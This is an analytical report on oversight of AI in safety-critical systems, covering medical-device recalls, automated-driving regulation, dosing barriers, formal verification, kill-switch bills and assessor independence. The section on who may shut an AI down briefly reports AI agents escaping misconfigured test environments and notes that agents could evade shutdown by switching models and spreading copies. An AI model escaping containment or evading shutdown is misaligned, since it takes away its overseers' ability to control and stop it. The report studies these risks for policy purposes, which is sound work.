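Public records contain more about a device's accuracy than about whether it helps patients, but even the information on accuracy is incomplete. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. The records reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices and no study for 218, and gave no information about studies for the other 180.

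By the end of August 2024, makers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, including 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. This gap is limited evidence for requiring studies, because the devices differed in other ways too. Makers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of the stand-alone software, so some of these recalls may have had nothing to do with AI. After adjusting for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that devices with missing information had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with a study. The plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference.

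*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer link between missing validation and recalls. The researchers matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The researchers adjusted for company type, year, and medical specialty, but not for whether the device contained hardware, the factor with the strongest association in the later study. Together, the two studies justify suspicion of devices without clinical evidence, but they don't establish how many recalls better evidence would prevent.

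Lee and colleagues found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices. Many problems evidently appear when ordinary hospitals first use a device, before the vendor has had much time to update it. Ren and colleagues found that the most common problem among recalled devices concerned how people used them, possibly because hospitals used them in settings unlike the original ones.

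A change plan covers what the vendor does to the software, but a hospital's patients, scanners or staff can change while the software stays the same. In a 2021 study, University of Michigan researchers tested a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on their own hospital's records. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed the condition. The FDA hadn't reviewed that model, but an authorised one could fail in the same way at a hospital unlike those in its tests. Each hospital therefore needs to check a tool locally before switching it on, and again whenever something important changes.

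### Type approval in Europe and self-certification in the United States

European countries approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet the federal standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests some vehicles afterwards and can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. None of the federal standards specifies how well a vehicle must drive itself. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (May 2026) noted that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force, which leaves much of the control to states such as California.

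A vehicle manufacturer with European approval has to work out whether each software update affects anything the authority approved, and must go back to the authority if it does. An American manufacturer can send new driving software to its whole fleet overnight without asking NHTSA, so both fixes and new faults can reach vehicles quickly.

Waymo's recall in December 2025 illustrates the American approach. The company recalled the software in about 3,000 driverless taxis because they could drive past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported further cases after Waymo updated the software to fix the problem. Under type approval, an authority might have asked for evidence that the fix worked before the cars used it, but children would have been exposed to the original fault during the review.

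### The UN regulation on automated driving

On June 24, 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for a UN regulation meant to make approval work for software that will keep changing. It applies to systems that do all the driving within their operating domain, including those that sometimes ask a person to take over. Such a system must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026).

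The manufacturer must supply a safety case and back it with results from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Officials also audit its safety management system, which is its procedures for finding and controlling risks from design to retirement. Once vehicles are in use, the manufacturer must monitor them and report significant safety events, and each vehicle must record data that investigators can examine. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirm that the drafts relied more on the safety case, the audit and these in-use requirements than on tests with a fixed pass mark.

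That balance suits a changing product, because an audit of how the manufacturer develops and checks updates stays relevant to the next version. But it leaves the standard vaguer than aviation's, which has a figure for catastrophic failures, and two authorities could reasonably disagree about what counts as a careful driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs, guidance on applying the rules, including how to structure the safety case, went to the World Forum's session in November 2026.

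The rules exist in two versions because they belong to two treaties:

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global technical regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Members include | EU countries, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| Legal effect | Binding on countries that apply it | Each country decides whether to adopt it |
| Approval | By an authority, and valid in the other countries | By an authority or by self-certification |

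The regulation under the 1958 Agreement was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News (2026) reported in June that it would take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives governments six months to object. The regulation then takes effect unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members have objected. The countries that voted in June were unanimous, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so the target of January 2027 looks realistic.

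The vote alone changes nothing for the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country then begins its own process and may conclude that it can't adopt the rules. Until the United States adopts them, its regulators depend heavily on crash reports. NHTSA has applied to renew its reporting requirement for another three years, with fewer demands on manufacturers.

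### Cruise loses its permits

California can withdraw permission much faster than a government can rewrite a vehicle standard. In August 2023, state regulators allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On October 2, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the vehicle pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

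The state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless vehicles on October 24, 22 days after the accident. It found that the vehicles were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Officials said Cruise had not shown them the dragging in its first presentation, and that they learned of it from another agency. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November, and a year later it admitted giving federal investigators a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

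The suspension worked because the permit covered a particular company's service and the department could stop that service at once. But regulators can rely on evidence from operation only if the company that holds the recordings is honest. The recorders that the UN rules require would help most if an authority could read them without going through the manufacturer. The EU AI Act's monitoring duties for dosing controllers leave the data with the provider, so a waterworks regulator could end up depending on the provider for evidence, as the Californian officials depended on the company.

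### Waymo's crash record

Operating evidence can also support an approval. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo studied 56.7 million miles that the company's vehicles drove without a driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA and compared their rate with a calculated rate for people driving similar vehicles on similar roads in the same places. Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, although this rests on very few cases. Its rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

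These differences are too large to be due to chance, and probably too large to be due entirely to flaws in the comparison. But all the researchers worked for Waymo, and the human crash rate is partly an estimate because police records miss many minor crashes. The human figures also include drivers who were drunk or looking at their phones, so a system can beat that average and still fall short of the careful driver in the UN rules. The 56.7 million miles driven are too few to compare death rates, since human drivers would cause only about 0.6 deaths over that distance at the national rate.

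Waymo also changed its software repeatedly over those miles, so the version on the road today has hardly any record of its own. The study is better evidence about how Waymo develops and releases software, and it supports the UN decision to audit that process. It is weaker evidence about new conditions, such as motorways or snow. Crash figures also don't capture every fault, because a car that wrongly passes a school bus appears in them only if it hits someone.

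### Models that a supplier can replace within weeks

All these arrangements depend on the company responsible for the product controlling its updates. A vendor that builds a hospital tool on a general-purpose model hosted by another company lacks that control. The supplier may replace the model within weeks, and the vendor can't write a change plan for modifications it neither chooses nor hears about in advance. The FDA has apparently not had to deal with this yet. According to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026), no device authorised by September 2026 used generative AI or a large language model.

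Suppose a hospital wants to check 3,000 answers from such a tool before relying on it, and its doctors can review 100 every working day. The check takes six weeks. If the supplier replaces the model every eight weeks, the hospital can use each version for two weeks before the next check begins.

A tool that only sorts scans is easier to retest, because the hospital can confirm the correct answers once and run later versions on the same scans overnight. The hospital must keep those scans secret from the supplier and replace some of them regularly, or the results will gradually overstate how well the tool works. A model that writes reports produces new text with every version, so someone has to read the output each time. Doctors could review a smaller sample, but that would support only a more limited claim about the model.

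The practical solution is to stop the model from changing. A regulator could require the supplier to keep one version for a stated period, give notice before replacing it, and run the old and new versions side by side during the change. Attestation could confirm which version is running if the supplier's hardware supports it. The model's instructions and search tools must also stay fixed, because changing either can alter the output as much as replacing the model. If a supplier won't accept these terms, its model isn't suitable for work where safety depends on the model's output being correct.

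### When a barrier's approval survives an update

A certified dosing limiter avoids most of these problems, because its approval can outlast any number of updates to the AI. This holds only while the assumptions behind the limiter's approval remain true, and some changes break them:

| What the approval assumed | A change that breaks it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The AI rarely requests a dangerous dose | A new version runs the plant closer to the limit | The limiter has to act more often, so its rare failures cause more accidents |
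| Every dangerous command passes through the barrier | A new version also controls the disinfectant pump | No limit applies to the disinfectant |
| The fallback has enough time to work | An update raises the port truck's speed from 10 to 14 metres per second | The truck needs 31.5 metres to stop instead of 17.5 |
| The limit suits the plant | The utility buys coagulant that is 25% stronger | The largest permitted dose contains 25% more of the chemical |

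The last change doesn't involve the AI, so a utility that reviews the barrier only after software updates would miss it. Fallbacks also depend on assumptions. Pulling over after a collision is usually safe, but the Cruise vehicle dragged the pedestrian while doing so.

A plant can detect the first kind of change by counting how often the limiter acts, but this may be slow. Suppose the approval was based on one dangerous request every two years, and an update raises this to five a year. The accident rate then rises tenfold, from one in 10,000 years to one in 1,000. If the plant investigates whenever the limiter acts twice within three months, it will have very few false alarms but only about a 36% chance of noticing the change in the first three months. Counting the doses that come within 10% of the limit would probably reveal the change sooner, because near misses are more common than dangerous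 requests.

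## Whether safety rules can be written and a barrier can apply them

When a utility buys stronger coagulant, someone has to lower the dosing limit. Until they do, a barrier in perfect working order will permit an overdose. In their proof, Wang and colleagues simply assume that people can write adequate rules. Whether people can do so depends on the kind of harm, and a barrier also needs more than a good rule. It can prevent a harm only if four conditions hold:

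- **Measurable harm.** People can state the harm in terms of something the barrier can measure.
- **Truthful sensors.** The readings that reach the barrier are accurate.
- **A reachable safe state.** A safe condition exists, and the barrier can bring it about in time.
- **No other path.** Every route from the AI to the harm passes through the barrier.

| What the AI does | Measurable harm | Truthful sensors | Reachable safe state | No other path |
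|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heats a pressure vessel | Yes | Yes, with maintenance | Yes, by releasing steam | Nearly |
| Balances a power grid | Mostly | Yes | Only if most of the grid keeps running | Mostly |
| Gives medical advice | Rarely | None on the patient | No, because silence can also harm | No |
| Writes code | In part | Yes, on a test computer | Yes, until people depend on the code | Only while the code is isolated |

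### A pressure vessel

Suppose an AI controls a 2-megawatt heater that boils water in a steel vessel. Engineers can calculate how much pressure the steel will bear, so the safety rule is a single pressure limit. A relief valve enforces this limit with a spring, opening when the steam pushes harder than the spring does. The valve needs no separate sensor or software that could give a false reading.

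To choose the valve, the engineer assumes the worst command the AI could give, which is full power with the outlet closed. At about 10 bar, or ten times atmospheric pressure, it takes roughly 2 megajoules to turn a kilogram of hot water into steam. The heater can therefore produce at most

2 MW ÷ 2 MJ/kg = 1 kg of steam per second

A relief valve that can release fluid faster than it can build up in a pressure vessel will hold the pressure down whatever the AI does. However, corrosion can thin the vessel's wall until the original pressure limit is too high, and deposits can jam the valve. Inspectors have to look for both, so even this barrier depends partly on certification.

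### A correct rule and a false reading

Most barriers need a sensor. In December 2005, petrol overflowed from a storage tank at Buncefield, north of London, and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. The rule was to stop filling before the tank was full, and nobody disputed it. But the gauge had stuck, so the control room's screen showed a steady level while the tank kept filling. A separate switch should have cut off the flow, but it didn't work because staff hadn't fitted the padlock that held its test lever in position.

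Comparing the stuck gauge with other readings could have revealed the fault, because petrol was entering the tank at hundreds of cubic metres an hour and the level couldn't have been steady. A waterworks could similarly compare the pump's reported dose with the fall in the coagulant tank's level. Such checks are particularly useful where the AI and the barrier share a sensor, since one fault can then give both a wrong reading.

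### A power grid has no safe way to stop

An AI that balances a power grid adjusts how much power stations produce so that supply matches demand. Any mismatch changes the grid's frequency within seconds. Sensors in many places measure nearly the same frequency, so a false reading is easy to detect. But a barrier can't protect the grid by switching it off, because that would cause the blackout the barrier has to prevent.

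As a last resort, a grid can disconnect some customers to save the rest. On August 9, 2019, lightning struck a power line in England, and generators supplying nearly 1,900 megawatts went offline within about two minutes. The grid operator held about 1,000 megawatts of fast reserve, enough to cover the largest single loss it planned for. When the frequency fell from 50 to 48.8 hertz, relays cut off about 1.1 million customers, including Newcastle Airport, and the grid recovered. The rule for reserves was precise and measurable, but it didn't cover two large losses at once.

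Software on some commuter trains also applied a protective rule, shutting the trains down when the power supply's frequency fell below 49 hertz. This protected their electronics, but drivers couldn't restart many of the trains without a technician, so passengers were stranded for hours.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) nevertheless considers grids a good use for formal guarantees, because engineers understand grids well. Her post describes a version of the Simplex architecture that doesn't need a safe stop. A verifier looks only two steps ahead to check that the fallback controller could still bring the system back to normal, so it never has to predict the AI's behavior over a whole day.

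Someone still has to prove that the fallback can do this. ARIA accepts in its 2026 programme thesis that a direct proof may be out of reach for a neural network that controls a grid. It suggests searching for a certificate instead, such as a Lyapunov function. This gives each state *x* of the grid a score *V*(*x*), which is zero when the grid is in balance and positive otherwise. Suppose a checker confirms that, until the grid is in balance, every step lowers the score by at least *c*:

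*V*(*x*_next) ≤ *V*(*x*) − *c*

The grid must then return to balance within *V*(*x*) ÷ *c* steps, where *V*(*x*) is the starting score and *c* is the minimum drop per step. For example, if the score starts at 30 and falls by at least 2 every second, the grid recovers within 15 seconds. As in Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, an untrusted AI can do the searching. But the proof would have to assume a maximum loss of supply, and in 2019 that assumption was wrong.

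### Harm that travels through people

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his chest hurts after moving furniture, and it advises him to rest. That is good advice if he strained a muscle, but it could be fatal if he is having a heart attack. A barrier that checks the answer cannot find out which he has. Blocking the answer may not help, because he might then do nothing or get the same advice from another chatbot.

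Some parts of medicine are easier to protect than others. If the patient's record is correct, a barrier in a prescribing system can block a dose above the maximum or a drug to which the patient is allergic. It can't tell whether the doctor or the AI has diagnosed the right disease. Ammann agrees that her approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify safety formally. She also excludes problems that depend on what individual people do.

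Code can cause harm long after an AI has written it. A program that deletes every file older than 30 days is useful in a folder of temporary files and disastrous in an archive of patient records. The code is the same in both places, so checking it alone can't show whether it is safe to run. A barrier around a test computer can keep the program away from the network and from real files, but it can't restrict the program once somebody copies it to a hospital's server.

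Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour through software, data and rules has fundamental limits, partly because even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. That doesn't rule out useful checks, since verifying neural networks is also NP-complete and tools can still verify many small ones. In a comment on Dickson's post on formal verification, Omohundro argues that nobody has to verify arbitrary software if engineers design their systems for verification. This is a good answer for new code with a clear specification, but it doesn't help with the deleted patient records, where the mistake is in how someone used the code.

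### The dispute over guarantees about the physical world

Dickson's post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. One of its examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs wouldn't make the onboard software fail, but proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, removing every software fault would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

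Dickson's harder case is a DNA synthesiser with a proof that it can't make anything harmful. He thinks the proof would require simulating a virus in a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of a single, very simple cell, whereas a body has about 36 trillion cells. Someone would also have to measure the body's starting condition, and by 2024 Google had mapped about a millionth of one brain. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also says that such a proof would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

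Supporters reply that the task is easier than their critics assume. Ammann explains that a world model has to be correct but not exact. For example, a model can reliably predict that a tank will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its temperature. For a virus, she proposes checking whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell, and treating the sequence as dangerous if one could. She accepts that this test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies.

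Omohundro's simpler proposal is that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the machine would make only those. This is the most convincing reply, because a small program can check a sequence against a list without having to judge its biology. The board's experts still have to make that judgment before they add a sequence, so the barrier enforces a decision that people have to trust.

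Dickson also accuses supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. The researcher Agustín Martinez Suñe correctly replies that this misdescribes the position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, which allows a specification to set a limit on the probability of harm. The criticism fits Tegmark and Omohundro better, since they call proof the only path to guaranteed control.

Dickson's point about inspection has held up well. A proof describes a particular machine, and a buyer can't easily confirm that the physical machine matches that description, with no defects or hidden changes. Ammann proposes using cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware to address this, but someone still has to certify them.

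In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complained that supporters talk about well-understood, closed systems when defending the approach's feasibility, but about dangerous near-future AI when explaining why the work matters. He called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair to a proposal less than a year old. ARIA has since put cybersecurity ahead of physical plants, so no one has yet given the demonstration that would settle the dispute.

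He also thought monitoring a running system would be pointless if its designers really had a guarantee. That seems wrong, because the guarantee holds only while the world model matches reality.

### False interventions and bypassed barriers

A barrier that interferes when nothing is wrong gives operators a reason to switch it off, and its false interventions can easily outnumber its correct ones. A barrier that checks one dosing command a minute, or 525,600 a year, and wrongly blocks one in 10,000 will make about 53 false interventions a year. If the AI requests a dangerous dose once every two years, operators will deal with about 105 false interventions for each correct one.

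People soon stop taking such a device seriously. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of computer alerts about drug safety. Some of those alerts were probably unimportant, but getting used to dismissing them makes it easier to dismiss an important one. Too many alarms can also overwhelm the people responding to them. Before an explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in 11 minutes.

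On the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where 11 people died in 2010, the general alarm wasn't set to sound automatically. The rig's chief electronics technician testified that managers hadn't wanted false alarms to wake people at night. Transocean, the rig's owner, said the setting was deliberate and followed accepted maritime practice.

Bypassing is also common in ordinary factories. In a survey that German accident insurers published in 2006, safety specialists estimated that people bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines at least some of the time. The figure doesn't come from inspections, but even half that rate would undermine any safety calculation that assumes a working barrier.

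Regulators have long tried to put barriers out of operators' reach. Steamboat crews in the United States used to weigh down their boilers' safety valves to gain speed, and in 1852 Congress let inspectors secure a valve so that the crew couldn't tamper with it. A lock works well if the rule it enforces is nearly always right. If the rule is often wrong, the plant should treat each bypass as evidence about the rule. It could let staff suspend a barrier for an hour, then have the barrier switch back on automatically and report the suspension to the regulator. If operators suspend the dosing limit in every heavy storm, the limit probably doesn't allow for muddy water.

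### Who writes the rules and holds the keys

People who agree on the chemistry may still disagree about the maximum dose. A lower limit reduces the harm from an overdose but gives the plant less room to respond to a flood. ARIA is funding research on how the people affected could help choose acceptable levels of risk. It expects this to become more important as AI produces more of the proofs, because trust will then depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions.

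Whoever holds the signing key can replace the rule. An operator with the only key can widen the limit to save money. If a distant regulator has the only key, the plant may not be able to change an unsuitable limit when the river floods at 3 a.m. One solution is to give the operator, the regulator and an independent engineer one key each. Any one of them could tighten the limit, but widening it would take two. The limit could still be changed in either direction if one key were lost.

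A tighter limit is not always safer, as this arrangement assumes it is. If someone at a waterworks lowered the maximum dose of disinfectant to zero, the town would get untreated water. The plant therefore needs a minimum dose that no single key holder can remove.

### Who may shut an AI down

In 2026, AI agents in misconfigured test environments reached systems outside them. Members of Congress proposed several laws that year on stopping dangerous AI, and the proposals differ most in who would decide to stop it. They include the AI Kill Switch Act (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026), the AI Emergency Button Act (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026), and the Frontier Act (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

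| Bill | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | After a covered incident, in consultation with commerce and intelligence officials |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company that developed the AI | When the company chooses |
| Frontier Act | The commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict development | If a company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk" |

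A company can act quickly and knows its own system, but it loses money when it shuts a product down. A government department doesn't have that conflict of interest, but it depends on the company for information. The AI Kill Switch Act, which was still in committee in late November, would give companies 15 days to report an incident and impose penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

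The bill as introduced covers only very large systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. It would probably not have applied to the July attack on Hugging Face, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

In September, Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to fast-track the Emergency Button bill. He objected that an open-ended requirement could cover medical software and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into tools that analyse prescriptions. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) find it "dangerously unclear" who would use such a switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

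A kill switch protects less well than a barrier because someone has to notice the danger and decide to act. It may also miss some paths to harm. In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND says that stopping an AI in one building could be "trivially easy", for instance by cutting the power. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, says this might not stop an agent on the internet, because the small program that runs the agent can switch to another company's model if it loses the first, and copies of that program can be on many computers.

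Shutting down a widely used model creates its own hazard. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that businesses could lose essential workflows overnight. Suppose 500 waterworks relied on one hosted model, and each had a fallback that failed to start once in 100 attempts. A national shutdown order would leave about five towns without working control of their water treatment on the same day. A regulator should require each plant to practise running without the AI before anyone has the power to switch it off.

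### Where enforcement is strong

Technical enforcement is strongest where a physical limit separates safe operation from dangerous operation and the plant can tolerate an intervention. Limits on pressure, temperature, a truck's speed and dose meet both conditions. Enforcement also works well where people can list in advance what a system may do, such as which DNA sequences a machine may make or which network addresses a program may contact. On a power grid, it can be effective if a proven backup controller and enough reserve power are always available.

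For diagnosis, advice and code that people will use elsewhere, a barrier can stop only the few errors that someone has managed to define. In a hospital, for example, it could block a tenfold overdose but would let through a normal dose of the wrong drug.

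## Whether the assessors are independent and competent

No barrier can detect a normal dose of the wrong drug, so a hospital that uses AI for diagnosis has to rely on someone's judgement that the tool is good enough. That judgement is useful only if the assessor knows enough to recognise a bad tool and is free to fail it.

In most industries, the company being assessed chooses and pays the assessor. Under the EU AI Act, too, the provider normally chooses which notified body to hire, although accreditation bodies check that notified bodies are competent and impartial. Boeing had even closer ties to its assessors, because its own employees approved parts of its designs on the regulator's behalf.

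Suppose an assessor charges a vendor €50,000 a year and expects to keep the client for ten years. Refusing a certificate puts €500,000 of fees at risk, and other vendors may avoid an assessor known for refusals. If a bad certificate would cost the assessor €10 million in damages and lost business, leniency is cheaper whenever the chance of exposure is below 5%. Few assessors would make this calculation deliberately, but strict ones will tend to lose clients to lenient ones. A regulator can reduce the incentive to be lenient by not letting vendors choose their assessors, or by making bad certificates much more likely to be exposed.

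### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested both remedies together in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to have a yearly audit, with three visits to measure emissions. The plants hired and paid the auditors. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could decertify an auditor for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

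The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and placed about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
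4. In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust from the boilers), but 59% were above it in the repeat readings.

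| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings that auditors reported just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit when someone repeated them | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. An auditor who invents a figure has good reason to choose one in this range, because it passes without looking suspiciously clean. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although the last two rows show that some auditors still invented figures.

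Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules. This is a problem for any system that relies mainly on accrediting trustworthy assessors, because the firms' honesty depended on who had hired them and who might check their work.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), mostly through cleaner waste water. The size of this effect is uncertain, since it shrinks to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the improvement. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator ordered a disconnection or threatened closure in more than 70% of cases where a reading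 exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was under one and a half times the limit. Honest auditing therefore seems to change a company's behaviour mainly when a bad report leads to a serious penalty.

Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four rules. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. They argue that the rules depend on one another. An auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing figures if there were no repeat readings, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients without random assignment. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the auditors and the people checking them might have begun to collude. The researchers tentatively estimate a cost of $1,300 and a benefit of $7,300 per plant.

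An AI regulator could copy random assignment and central payment without much difficulty, but repeat readings would work for only part of an assessment. A second assessor could rerun a chest-scan tool on the same confidential scans, or feed a dosing controller the same recorded river data, and compare results. This kind of check doesn't work for an opinion that a vendor's risk management is adequate. A regulator that wants to check its assessors should therefore make them base as much of the verdict as possible on tests that someone else can repeat.

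### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

The Gujarat auditors often knew that their reports were false. An assessor can also fail because a company deceives it and it doesn't check carefully enough. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel named in its documents. Surgeons put PIP implants into at least 300,000 women worldwide.

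PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. It announced all eight of its visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone beforehand. TÜV Rheinland never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. French officials discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

PIP went bankrupt, so patients sued TÜV Rheinland. In February 2017, the European Court of Justice ruled in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* that EU law at the time gave a notified body no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court left the question of when a notified body must compensate patients to national law.

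National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because nothing showed that TÜV Rheinland had received such evidence. In another PIP case in 2020, the same court accepted that a notified body can be liable to patients and sent the case back to a lower court. In France, after several conflicting rulings, the Paris Court of Appeal held in May 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. One argument against the company was that PIP's purchasing records would have revealed the fraud, because PIP had bought far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it was making. TÜV Rheinland has always maintained that it was also a victim of the deception.

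Since the scandal, EU law has required notified bodies for medical devices to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of the product. The vendor of a chest-scan tool normally comes under these rules. For software, the equivalent of testing a sample is to test the copy that a hospital is running and confirm that it matches the approved one. The vendor of a dosing controller assesses its own product, so it can expect no such visit.

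### Peer review after Three Mile Island

American nuclear operators took a different approach by assessing one another. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. About every two years, an INPO team visits each plant for around two weeks to watch people work. The team includes engineers and operators on loan from other companies, who are hard to fool because they know what a well-run control room looks like. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5 and presents the result to the company's chief executive.

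Operators have some financial reason to take the grade seriously. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Federal law also requires every operator to contribute up to about $158 million per reactor if an accident exhausts the affected plant's own liability insurance. Another meltdown could also turn the public against every plant. Joseph Rees took the title of his 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, from this shared exposure.

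Peer pressure from INPO changed the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania only after the federal regulator, the NRC, had used its legal power. INPO had criticised the plant privately for years with little effect. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company's board a severe assessment of its management, and in 1988 the president resigned and the chairman retired early.

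The industry's record improved greatly under INPO, with unplanned automatic shutdowns falling from about seven per reactor in 1980 to well under one a year by the early 2000s. This is weaker evidence than the evidence from Gujarat, because every American plant joined, which left no comparison group, and the NRC tightened its own rules in the same period. INPO has also missed serious faults. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about 17 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors had noticed. The public can't easily judge INPO's work, because its reports are confidential.

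Peer review suits companies that don't compete. Most nuclear operators in 1979 were regional monopolies, so an engineer could study another company's plant without carrying secrets to a rival. AI developers compete fiercely and would be reluctant to let a rival's staff examine their training methods. Waterworks are a much better match, since each supplies its own town. An engineer from another waterworks would know to ask when anyone last cleaned the cloudiness meter, and wouldn't depend on the plant for future fees. Waterworks lack the shared liability, but a mutual insurer could supply some of it by charging more to plants that do badly in reviews.

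### Who audits the AI developers

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law, SB 315, applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ calculations. From January 1, 2028, each company must hire an auditor every year. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents it publishes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest.

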